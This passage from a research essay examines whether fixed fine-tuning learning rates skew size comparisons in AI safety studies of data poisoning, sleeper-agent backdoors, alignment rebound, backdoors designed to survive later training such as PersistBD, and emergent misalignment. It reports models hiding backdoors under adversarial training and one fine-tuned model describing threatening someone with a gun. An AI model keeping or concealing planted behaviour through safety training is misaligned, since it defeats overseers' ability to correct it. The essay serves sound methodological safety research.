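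From 8 to 70 billion parameters, relative strength in Llama grows roughly as the 0.25 power of the number of parameters, while in Qwen 2 it grows roughly as the 0.03 power. The regression measures the trend per unit of log size, so if learned scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of relative strength, the Llama slope should be about seven times the Qwen slope.

The published numbers do not settle whether it is. Bowen and colleagues estimated a slope for each series but report the figures only for Gemma-2, and plot learned score against model size for the others. They describe Gemma-2 as the only series with the opposite trend, so neither Qwen series seems to have clearly declined with size. If the Qwen slopes are about as steep as the Llama ones, the formula could explain very little of the overall result. If learned score rises steeply with size in Llama but stays nearly flat in Qwen,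 the learning rate becomes a plausible explanation.

Even then, a difference between the two families could have other causes, such as how Meta and Alibaba trained their models to refuse. The Llama slopes would also be imprecise, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each came in only two sizes within the study's range.

The Llama series contribute at most seven of the 24 models, so they cannot account for the overall trend on their own unless their slopes are unusually steep. The formula does not cover Gemma or Yi, so these sweeps do not show whether those models' best learning rates fall with width, as in Llama, or stay nearly constant, as in Qwen.

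### What training length suggests about the effect

A ratio of 1.7 matters only if learned scores are sensitive to a change of that size. Bowen and colleagues did not vary the learning rate, but they tested the models after every epoch, and training for more epochs is a rough substitute for training at a higher learning rate.

The comparison has to allow for the falling learning rate, since later epochs move the weights less. Each model had received 36% of its total learning rate, summed over all steps, by the end of the first epoch, 64% by the end of the second, 84% by the third, 96% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. The running total grew by a factor of 1.78 between the end of the first epoch and the end of the second, almost the same as the ratio between the two Llama sizes.

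If relative strength were all that mattered, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after five epochs should have about the same learned score as a 70-billion-parameter one after 1.8 epochs. The average slope for Harmful QA implies a gap of 0.137 between models of these sizes at the end of training. For relative strength to explain a gap that large in Llama, the 70-billion-parameter model's learned score would have to rise by about 0.137 between epochs 1.8 and 5. If the score was nearly flat by epoch 1.8, the ratio of 1.7 could explain only a small part of the gap.

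Bowen and colleagues plotted the scores after every epoch, so researchers could check this without training new models. The check would be approximate because extra epochs repeat the same examples, whereas a higher learning rate means larger steps on each one. Early-epoch scores also come from models still training at a fairly high learning rate.

The slopes in the table are too weak as evidence to establish whether larger models learn harmful behavior faster or would end up more harmful however long training lasted. On Harmful QA, the slope grew by two-thirds between the first and second epochs and then hardly changed. If small models were merely slower and every model was approaching the same final score, the gap between them should eventually have closed. It didn't, but the last three epochs accounted for only 36% of the summed learning rate, so the small models may not have had enough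 training to catch up.

The amount of harmful data also affects how strong the treatment is. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), a longer version of the study that covers 23 models, Bowen and colleagues tested whether the size trend depends on the harmful share. It did after one epoch on Harmful QA, where the slope was about 0.10 higher at a share of 2% than at 0.5%, a large difference compared with the average slope of 0.037. The difference had disappeared by the fifth epoch. On Sentiment Steering, the slope was instead about 0.09 lower at the higher share.

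Bowen and colleagues call this evidence mixed and warn against reading too much into it because the analysis was exploratory. One possible explanation is that a stronger treatment first widens the gap between sizes, because larger models respond sooner, and then narrows it as those models approach their maximum score. A higher learning rate could do the same. If so, an experiment with the same models and data might find a different slope at 1e-5 or 2e-4 than at 5e-5.

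### An earlier study that did change the learning rate

Bowen and colleagues designed their experiment partly in response to mixed results in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Wan and colleagues trained T5, an older Google language model, to follow instructions on a wide range of tasks, using versions with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. They planted a trigger phrase, such as "James Bond", in some of the training examples.

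In one experiment, the poisoned examples taught the models to treat any text containing the phrase as positive. They made up 100 of roughly 5,000 training examples, or about 2%, and the models trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5. Wan and colleagues then measured how often the models misclassified negative texts containing the phrase, on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. The rate was about 40% for the smallest model and above 90% for the other two. The larger models also needed fewer training steps to reach a given misclassification rate.

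In the other experiment, the poisoned examples taught the models to repeat the trigger phrase whatever the task, and Wan and colleagues measured how far performance dropped when the phrase appeared. This time the larger model was less affected, with an average drop of 25.0 points for the 11-billion-parameter model and 36.9 for the 770-million-parameter one. They do not give a learning rate for this experiment. If they used the same rate for every size, a fixed rate does not always make larger models look more susceptible. But a difference of about 12 points is not strong evidence of a reversed trend, because results could vary a lot between runs. With 18 poisoned tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points.

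Wan and colleagues also tested a lower learning rate as a defense, which measures sensitivity more directly than the number of epochs does. For the 3-billion-parameter model, cutting the rate from 1e-5 to 1e-6 reduced misclassification from 92.8% to 29.9%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by only 8.0%. The poisoned behavior was thus much more sensitive to the learning rate than the main task was. Schreiber and Goldstein later found the same pattern for emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

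These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the learning rate contributed to the size result. The width of these T5 models doubles at each size step, from 1024 to 2048 to 4096. In theory, one Adam step in full fine-tuning could therefore change the outputs of the 3-billion-parameter model up to twice as much as those of the 770-million-parameter one. If misclassification changes linearly with the logarithm of the learning rate between the two tested rates, halving the rate would lower it by about 19 points. The learning rate would then explain roughly a third of the gap between the two models, which was about 53 points.

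The real share could be larger, because the response was probably not linear. Misclassification was only 21.4% after two epochs, and the biggest changes came between the third and sixth, so doubling the training over that range accounted for much of the total effect. If the smallest model was on this steep part of the curve, a twofold difference in effective learning rate could explain most of the gap. The share could also be smaller, because with Adafactor, the optimizer Google used for the original T5 models, the theoretical difference between these widths is a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.

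If the same straight line applied to the Llama models, a ratio of 1.7 would correspond to a difference of about 15 points. This shows only that the effect could be large enough to matter, because Wan and colleagues studied a different architecture and a behavior tied to a trigger phrase, and their training method may have made the models more sensitive to the learning rate than LoRA would.

In a later experiment, in 2025, Anthropic poisoned pretraining data instead of fine-tuning data. It trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. For a given number of these documents, the attack worked about equally well at every size. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model saw about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest. Larger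 models may have been more sensitive to each poisoned document, and the extra clean text may have canceled the difference. The results therefore don't contradict those of Bowen and colleagues, who gave every model the same amount of clean data.

### The reversed trend in Gemma-2

Larger Gemma-2 models learned less of the harmful behavior than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after seeing the results for all eight model series. The most extreme of eight noisy estimates is likely to exaggerate the true effect, so they corrected for this by adjusting each series' slope toward the average of all the series, more strongly when the estimate was noisier.

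| Dataset | Corrected Gemma-2 slope after epoch 5 | Probability that the true slope is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.063 | 96.2% |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | above 99.9% |
| Code Backdoor | −0.011 | 63.7% |

On Harmful QA, the Gemma-2 trend slopes down as steeply as the average trend slopes up. The longer version of the study used a different correction, which also gave 95% intervals entirely below zero for Harmful QA and Sentiment Steering, but not for Code Backdoor.

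A fixed learning rate that acts more strongly on wider models does not easily explain the reversal in Gemma-2, where the largest model learned less than the smallest. Width doubles from 2304 in the 2-billion-parameter model to 4608 in the 27-billion-parameter one. If the Llama exponent also applied to Gemma-2, the fixed rate would have been about 1.7 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest, relative to each model's best rate. Correcting the learning rate would then make the reversal even steeper.

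The fixed rate could produce a reversal if it damaged the larger models, since incoherent answers get low scores. Nothing in the published results suggests such damage, and 5e-5 is a low rate by the formula, although the small batches make that less certain. The harmfulness score combines refusal with how specific and convincing an answer is, so examining these parts separately would help test this explanation. A large Gemma-2 model that still refused after fine-tuning would be more robust, whereas one that complied with vague or garbled answers might have been damaged by too high a learning rate.

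Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, may be unusual, because it was more vulnerable than models of similar size from other series. They mention distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, as a possible cause. If so, the reversal results from how Google trained the small models and is weak evidence about the effect of size.

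Leaving out Gemma-2 strengthens the overall trend. The slopes become statistically significant for all three datasets after every epoch, except for Code Backdoor after the first epoch, where the result is borderline. But removing a series because it goes against the trend tends to strengthen the trend whether or not it is real, so the estimates that include all eight series are safer.

### Other explanations and how to test them

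Bowen and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, but they thought it unlikely to give substantially different results. One of their reasons was that LoRA trains an approximately constant share of the parameters across models. At a fixed rank that share falls as width increases, but this mistake probably does little harm to their conclusion. If the smaller share did limit the larger models, it would make the size trend look weaker than it is.

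A better reason to expect similar results from LoRA and full fine-tuning is that Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate falls with width at the same pace in both. But this also implies that repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning at one fixed rate would repeat any bias from the learning rate.

Bowen and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the size trend but test neither. Larger models generally learn more from each example (sample efficiency), and this could apply to harmful examples too. Safety training may also be easier to undo in larger models. To distinguish these explanations, they propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for benign behavior. Researchers could, for instance, teach the models a harmless habit from the same small number of examples.

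This test would not isolate the learning rate. An equally steep benign trend would be consistent with either sample efficiency or a fixed rate that acts more strongly on wide models, because such a rate affects everything the models learn. A steeper trend for harmful behavior would suggest that something specific to safety training is involved. Even then, the learning rate could contribute if weakening refusals takes less training than teaching a new habit.

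The scoring raises a similar problem, because Bowen and colleagues deliberately measured both willingness to cause harm and ability to do so. If fine-tuning removed refusals equally from a small model and a large one, the large one could still score higher because it writes more specific and convincing answers. Reporting refusal rates separately would show how much of the trend comes from this difference in ability. A benign comparison would need the same precaution, since a larger model might also perform a harmless task better.

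The runs with no harmful examples could also help. Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken safety training by itself, and a higher effective learning rate might weaken it further. If larger models also became more harmful after training on book passages alone, part of the size trend would not depend on the harmful examples.

The most direct test would repeat the experiment on the 70-billion-parameter Llama models at a learning rate of about 2.9e-5, which is 5e-5 divided by 1.7, and leave the 8-billion-parameter models at 5e-5. According to the formula, both sizes would then train at the same percentage of their recommended rates. If the larger models still learned more harmful behavior by the same margin, the difference in relative learning rate that the formula predicts could not be the cause.

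## Experiments on whether larger models hold on to trained behavior

Size may also make trained behavior harder to remove. Experiments on this question usually plant a behavior, such as a backdoor that a trigger in the prompt activates, and then try to train it away. The learning rate can bias the comparison in either stage:

| Learning rate for larger models | Effect in the planting stage | Effect in the removal stage |
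|---|---|---|
| Same as for small models, although their best rate is lower | Stronger planting, which probably exaggerates persistence | Stronger removal, which understates persistence |
| Lowered in line with the best rate | Little bias | Little bias |
| Lowered further than that | Weaker planting, which probably understates persistence | Weaker removal, which exaggerates persistence |

The problem in the bottom row could easily arise in practice. For example, someone who tuned the learning rate on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and scaled it by parameter count would train the 32-billion-parameter model at about a sixth of the rate that the Thinking Machines width formula implies. The larger model could look resistant just because of this lower rate.

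### Sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Anthropic's models and then applied standard safety training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) lists three methods: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer), and adversarial training (which targets prompts that provoke the bad behavior). The backdoors persisted through all three, and adversarial training made the models better at hiding them.

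The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and were especially persistent in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

The learning rate could explain more or less of the size result, depending on the rates used for each model size in both planting and removing the behavior. If the removal rate was the same for every model and planting was equally strong, the larger models kept the behavior despite removal training at least as strong as the smaller models received. Anthropic may instead have lowered the removal rate for larger models, which is plausible because Haas and colleagues describe tuning the rate separately at each scale as the dominant practice for large models. If that cut matched how the best rate changes with size, it would leave little bias, but a larger cut could produce the trend.

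Without the learning rates, the effect of model size remains uncertain. The finding that backdoors can survive safety training does not depend on them in the same way, because it does not require comparing models of different sizes.

### Elasticity, resistance and rebound

*Language Models Resist Alignment*, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues at Peking University, divides elasticity, the pull back toward pretrained behavior, into two parts. Resistance is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behavior when developers try to align it. Rebound is the tendency of an aligned model to move back toward that behavior during further fine-tuning, and faster the more alignment training it has had.

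The resistance test used several versions of a model saved during fine-tuning. A later version was trained on answers from an earlier one, and the earlier version on answers from the later one, with the same prompts and settings. Training backward, toward the earlier version, brought the model closer to its target than training forward did in all 27 comparisons, which covered three tasks and three Llama models. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the measure, cross-entropy, also depends on how predictable the target model's answers are. A further test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model used KL divergence, which measures only the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was 0.280 after training backward and 0.457 after training forward.

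The rebound test measured how many unsafe examples it took to bring a safety-trained model nearly back to its pretrained behavior. Llama 2 needed 961 after training on 1,000 safe examples but only 729 after 10,000. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the number fell from 923 to 598. In both cases, the extra safe examples had moved the model further from its pretrained behavior, yet fewer unsafe examples brought it back.

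Differences in width cannot explain these results, since each comparison uses a single model. But the rebound result casts doubt on the table's planting column, which is based on the assumption that stronger planting makes a behavior last longer. In these experiments, more training on a behavior made it easier to undo. A higher effective learning rate during planting might also make it easier to undo, although taking larger steps is not equivalent to training on more examples.

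Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found further evidence of elasticity but did not compare model sizes. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless instructions at a learning rate of 2e-5, using either the examples with the largest gradients or examples with moderate ones. In Qwen, the large-gradient examples left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.14, against 0.18 with moderate-gradient examples) and further from its aligned version (0.25 against 0.17). Harmful requests succeeded 18.4% of the time after training on large-gradient examples and 5.8% after training on moderate-gradient ones. The choice of examples can therefore affect how far a model reverts even when the configured learning rate stays the same.

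Ji and colleagues also offer a theorem that treats training as data compression. Suppose the pretraining data is k times as large as the alignment data. A small amount of contrary data then worsens the model's fit to the alignment data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The theorem includes no learning rate because it models training as fitting all the data jointly. It also doesn't specify how elasticity changes with the number of parameters, so the claim that larger models are more elastic rests on experiments.

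### The size trend in Qwen models

For the main size experiment, Ji and colleagues used Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. One task used favorable and unfavorable film reviews, and the score was the share of the fine-tuned model's continuations that a classifier rated positive. The other used safe and unsafe answers to questions, and a separate model scored the fine-tuned model's own answers for safety.

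The larger models lost performance faster over the first negative examples and more slowly after that. Ji and colleagues interpret both changes as signs of greater elasticity, with a large model returning quickly to its pretrained behavior and then resisting being pushed beyond it.

Their main description of the training setup gives the optimizer (AdamW), its averaging constants and a weight decay of 0.01, but no learning rate. If the rate was the same at every size, width could explain part of the fast early fall. Qwen1.5 models of these sizes have widths of 1024, 2560 and 4096, so in theory an aligned step in full fine-tuning would change the layer outputs of the largest model four times as much as those of the smallest. The sweeps suggest a smaller difference. O'Neill and colleagues' interval for full fine-tuning of Qwen models implies that the best rate falls by a factor of 1 to 2.8 from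 the smallest model to the largest, and the Thinking Machines formula implies a factor of only 1.1. If the formula is the better guide, a fixed rate probably explains little of the early fall.

The early fall is also the part of the experiment most sensitive to the learning rate. With a batch size of 32, for instance, 100 examples provide only about three steps. If Adam's running averages start at zero, its first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, unless warmup reduces it. Bach and colleagues give another reason for caution, citing earlier work that found that aligned models sit in a "safety basin", a region of possible weights with sharp edges. A single large step can take a model out of the basin, so near an edge a modest difference in effective learning rate could have a large effect on safety.

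At first sight, the later slowing seems to rule out this explanation, because a stronger step should also make the later decline faster. But a model that falls quickly has less left to lose. Suppose that two models start with a score of 90% and approach 20%. The small model covers half the remaining distance every 400 examples, and the large one, whose steps are four times as effective, does so every 100:

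| Negative examples (invented scores) | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 79% | 55% |
| 500 | 49% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 22% | 20% |

Over the first 100 examples, the large model falls 35 points and the small one falls 11. Between 500 and 2,000 examples, the large model falls only 2 points and the small one falls 27. This matches the reported pattern, although the large model is moving along the same curve four times as fast and has no special resistance.

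Comparing the models at equal scores would help separate the two explanations. In the invented example, the small model takes 1,500 examples to fall from 49% to 22%, and the large one takes 375. If a real large model needed more examples than a small one to fall between the same two scores, stronger steps could not be the reason, and a fixed learning rate would have made the large model look less resistant than it was. The same would be true if the large model leveled off near its pretrained score while the small one kept falling well below its own. If Ji and colleagues instead lowered the rate for larger models, weaker training could explain the slow later declines but would make the fast early fall harder to explain.

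Ji and colleagues repeated the size comparison in two ways. They reversed the order, training on negative examples before positive ones, and they replaced supervised fine-tuning in the second stage with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Larger models again showed more elasticity, so the trend is unlikely to be specific to negative examples or to one training method. The learning rate could still explain it, because a stronger step would speed up learning in either order and can affect DPO too.

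Their experiment on pretraining data avoids the problem of width because it compares three versions of the same model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Scores fell faster at first and more slowly later in the versions with more pretraining, as they had in the larger Qwen models. Something other than width must therefore be able to produce the pattern. It could also affect the Qwen comparison if Alibaba trained its larger models on more text, because size, width and the amount of pretraining data would all increase together.

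### A backdoor planted during pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) do give the learning rates for a newer experiment, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which associated a trigger with a harmful command. They then used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into assistants that operate a computer's command line.

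The table shows how often the trigger worked in the most successful version of the attack. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of 32 sampled answers contained the command. The values are averages over three seeds, and the last column gives the range at the end of training.

| Parameters | Width | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
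| 0.6 billion | 1024 | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 2048 | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| 4 billion | 2560 | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |

The trend also appears in single answers, not only in the best of 32, with final success rates of 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. But results for the two smaller sizes overlap across seeds, and not every version of the attack shows a trend. When the trigger was a rare string and the poisoned text was example conversations, the final rate was 0.0% at all three sizes.

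Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining the association through later training. The table gives this only limited support, because DPO and reinforcement learning removed very little of the backdoor at any size. Almost all of the difference between sizes was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The larger models might have kept more of the backdoor during that stage, or they might have learned it more strongly in pretraining.

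Tests before supervised fine-tuning cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format. The 4-billion-parameter model scored from 1.3% to 85.0% in these tests, depending on the seed. Measuring the backdoor at intervals during supervised fine-tuning might show whether it appeared at similar strength in every model and then faded faster in the small ones.

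This study belongs in the top row of the opening table for both stages. Every model had a peak learning rate of 1e-3 in pretraining, then 4e-5 in supervised fine-tuning, 1e-6 in DPO and 2e-5 in reinforcement learning. Under the rule that Bjorck and colleagues fitted to pretraining runs, the best rate for the largest model would be about 0.65 times that for the smallest. Relative to each model's best rate, the shared pretraining rate was therefore about 1.5 times as high for the largest model as for the smallest. This higher relative rate might have planted the backdoor more strongly in the largest model, although a rate further above the one that minimizes loss does not necessarily help a model remember rare documents.

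In supervised fine-tuning, the bias is probably in the opposite direction. The largest model is 2.5 times as wide as the smallest, so an aligned step could change its layer outputs up to 2.5 times as much. The relative change in the weights may have been more equal, because typical weights were probably similar in size across the models when fine-tuning began. All three models had the same learning rate and weight decay for about 122,000 pretraining steps, and at the peak rate, weights take only about 5,000 steps to approach the size at which updates and weight decay balance.

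If clean fine-tuning erodes a backdoor as a side effect, the fixed rate should have eroded it at least as much in the larger models. The backdoor's persistence in those models through that stage would then be stronger evidence than it seems, but only if the backdoor started out equally strong across model sizes. The last two stages provide little evidence about the learning rate because both penalize a model for drifting from its starting behavior, which limits how much a larger effective step can change it.

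Larger models may also have learned more from the same poisoned documents, whatever the learning rate. In Anthropic's earlier pretraining experiment, poisoning was about equally successful across model sizes, but the larger models saw more clean text. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of clean text, which makes the sizes easier to compare but does not separate how well a model learns a backdoor from how well it retains it.

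### A backdoor that the smaller model kept better

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its comparison of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters starts from an ordinary backdoor that worked 100% of the time before clean supervised fine-tuning, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. The study also tests PersistBD, a version designed to survive later training. With the trigger at a random position, the success rates were:

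| Backdoor and stage | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, after supervised fine-tuning | 49% | 40% |
| Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | 55% | 44% |
| PersistBD, after supervised fine-tuning | 74% | 80% |
| PersistBD, after reinforcement learning | 74% | 81% |

The smaller model kept more of the ordinary backdoor, and the larger one kept more of PersistBD. If both models had the same learning rate during supervised fine-tuning, stronger removal in the larger, wider model could explain why it kept less of the ordinary backdoor. It would then have kept more of PersistBD despite the stronger removal. If the larger model had a lower rate, weaker removal could explain why it kept more of PersistBD, but the ordinary backdoor result would be harder to attribute to the learning rate.

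The differences are small, however. Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, so the gaps of 6 to 11 points have standard errors of about 6 or 7 points. An initial success rate of 100% can also hide differences in how firmly models have learned a backdoor, because the measure cannot go higher.

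## Safety experiments that adjusted the learning rate for each model

If a fixed learning rate causes a trend across model sizes, the trend should shrink or disappear once each model trains at a rate suited to it. Two groups of safety researchers varied the rate by model. Schreiber and Goldstein set it with a rule of thumb and still found more emergent misalignment in larger models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched separately for each model's most harmful settings and found effective ones for every model tested.

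### A size trend in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 to 671 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They trained the open models for one pass through 5,400 coding examples, which took 43 steps at a batch size of 128, using LoRA with a rank of 32 and an α of 64. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and a control version on secure code.

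Each version then completed 240 sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, three times each. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun. Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned.

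The table shows how far the insecure version scored below the control. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (p below 0.05).

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
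| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | not available |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both seeds. GPT-4o, which was fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, had a gap of 2.38. Across all 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap (p = 0.012).

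Of the safety experiments on model size, this one comes closest to testing whether a trend survives an adjusted learning rate. Each open model had its own rate, and the sizes span a factor of about 170. The control also removes damage that any fine-tuning would do, including some of the damage from an unsuitable rate. But Schreiber and Goldstein did not repeat the experiment with one rate for every model, so their results can't show how, if at all, adjusting the rate changed the trend.

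### The trend depends on a few large models

Thirteen models are few for a correlation, and the largest ones have a strong influence on it. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o alone might be driving the trend. Their published gaps allow a rough check, with each model's gap averaged over its seeds and its size on a logarithmic scale:

| Models included | Number of models | Correlation between size and gap |
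|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 0.75 |
| All except the two DeepSeek models | 11 | 0.61 |
| Only those below 200 billion parameters | 9 | 0.34 |

The figure for all 13 models is somewhat higher than the published 0.67, perhaps because the methods differ. The trend does not come from DeepSeek alone, but a correlation of 0.34 among nine models could easily be due to chance.

GPT-4o is a particularly uncertain data point. OpenAI has not published its size, so Schreiber and Goldstein use an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters. Elsewhere, they also report alignment scores of 90.4% for the control and 77.0% for the insecure version. If those percentages are on the same scale, the gap is 1.34 points instead of 2.38.

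Size also overlaps with model family, because both 671-billion-parameter models are from DeepSeek and the study includes no smaller DeepSeek model. Results within families are mixed. The average gap rises with size from 0.00 to 0.27 to 1.12 across the three instruction-tuned Qwen models, and from 0.07 to 1.53 between the two Llama base models. It falls from 0.20 to −0.02 between the instruction-tuned Llama models, although the larger one is also a newer version.

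Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The medical data is a better test of size because the small models' gaps are not all near zero. But many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which the medical data also covers. A larger model might score worse partly because it learned the bad medical advice more thoroughly, without generalizing further to other subjects.

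The larger models did not clearly become misaligned sooner on this data. The last checkpoint without a significant gap was at step 3 for both the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and DeepSeek-V3.1, and at step 4 for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. If stronger training steps had simply sped up the large models, they might be expected to show a significant gap first. This evidence is weak, however, because nearly every model showed one within the first few steps, leaving little room for differences.

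The medical results also make it unlikely that emergent misalignment requires some minimum model size. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters, based on their results for insecure code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used other datasets and found emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The small models in that paper gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. A threshold for insecure code could therefore reflect how much training on such code a model needs before its behavior changes, which depends on the learning rate.

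### The missing learning rates

Schreiber and Goldstein say they set the rates with "established scaling heuristics", but they publish neither the heuristics nor the rates. This omission matters because common heuristics can give different results, as Thinking Machines' width formula and parameter-count rule do for Qwen models. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lora_lr_multiplier* describes how to adapt a good LoRA rate from one model to another by multiplying it by the ratio of the two models' multipliers. Each multiplier combines the parameter-count rule with the usual increase for LoRA.

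The learning rates could not all have come from the width formula, because Thinking Machines calibrated it only for Llama and Qwen, and four of the 12 open models belong to other families. One of the four is DeepSeek-V3.1, which had by far the largest gap. If Schreiber and Goldstein used different rules for different families, that might explain part of the contrast between DeepSeek and the smaller models.

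Even the learning rate that best minimizes loss for each model might not make the treatment equal for safety. In this experiment, models learned to write insecure code well before they became broadly misaligned. In the run with its first seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the coding behavior by step 8, when its alignment gap was still near zero. The gap then grew sharply. At the last checkpoint without a significant gap, models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task on average.

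The heuristic brings every model to a low loss by step 43, but we can't infer much from this about how far each has gone beyond that point. The small models may resist misalignment, or they may have needed more steps to reach it. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base, for example, showed no significant gap until after steps 28 and 32, so both would have looked unaffected after 25 steps. Training the smaller models for longer, or at several higher rates, would show whether they eventually become misaligned too.

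The choice of α adds to the uncertainty about dose. It was twice the value Thinking Machines mostly used, which doubles the size of the first LoRA updates at a given learning rate and rank. Every open model in the study used this α, so it does not directly favor one size, but it could push some models past the point where misalignment begins and leave others just short of it.

### GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate

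The more strongly misalignment responds to the learning rate, the more a mistake in setting it would matter. Schreiber and Goldstein measured this response directly only in GPT-4o. Training at 0.03 times OpenAI's default rate cut the model's gap from 2.38 to 0.56 points, with little loss of coding performance.

They chose the low rate as a substitute for stopping early. OpenAI's service returns only the finished model, so they could not test GPT-4o at intermediate steps as they had the open models. They also considered splitting the data across a series of shorter fine-tuning jobs, but small portions had no measurable effect and large ones could skip past the start of misalignment. They did not try any other reduced rate.

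Two learning rates are too few to show how the gap varies with the rate. If the gap changes linearly with the logarithm of the rate, halving the rate reduces the gap by about 0.36 points. The width formula gives rates that differ by a factor of 1.7 between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Under the same assumption, that factor would change the gap by about 0.28 points, roughly a fifth of the 1.46-point difference between the two Llama base models.

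DeepSeek-V3.1's gap stayed near zero for several steps before rising quickly, and a model close to such a turning point could respond strongly to a small change in its learning rate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes a smoother pattern, with misalignment rising fairly steadily as training loss falls. It also warns that researchers who compare how strongly different datasets misalign models often overlook the learning rate. The same warning applies to comparisons of model sizes, although the paper did not compare sizes.

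### Why multipliers in closed services prevent size comparisons

OpenAI's service lets users scale the learning rate with a multiplier, but it does not show them the rate being scaled. A multiplier of 0.03 means 3% of a default that OpenAI chooses. That default may vary with the model and with other features of the job, such as the amount of data.

If a company's default learning rate were 1e-4 for its small model and 2e-5 for its large one (invented numbers), a researcher who left both multipliers at 1 would train the large model at a fifth of the small model's rate. This might be a good adjustment for size or an excessive one. The researcher could train both at the same rate by setting the small model's multiplier to 0.2, but nobody outside the company knows the default rates needed to calculate that.

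Knowing the absolute rate would not be enough either, because companies rarely publish a closed model's width or fine-tuning settings such as α. Using equal multipliers therefore neither fixes the learning rate across models nor properly adjusts it for scale.

Comparisons within one model are much safer. As long as the default stayed the same between jobs, GPT-4o trained at 3% of its earlier rate, whatever that rate was. The result is therefore useful evidence about dose, but it also shows how arbitrary GPT-4o's place in the size trend is. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a larger average gap than GPT-4o at the default rate, but at the reduced rate GPT-4o's gap of 0.56 is smaller than the average of 0.67 for Qwen3-30B-Base, which has less than a sixth of GPT-4o's estimated parameters.

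### Qwen3-235B, a large model that is not very wide

Qwen3-235B is harder to reconcile with the claim that learning rates explain the size trend, because it became misaligned with both seeds but its size comes mainly from features other than width. According to NVIDIA's *Qwen3-235B-A22B*, it is a mixture-of-experts model with 94 layers and 128 experts (alternative blocks of weights), and only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters are active for each token.

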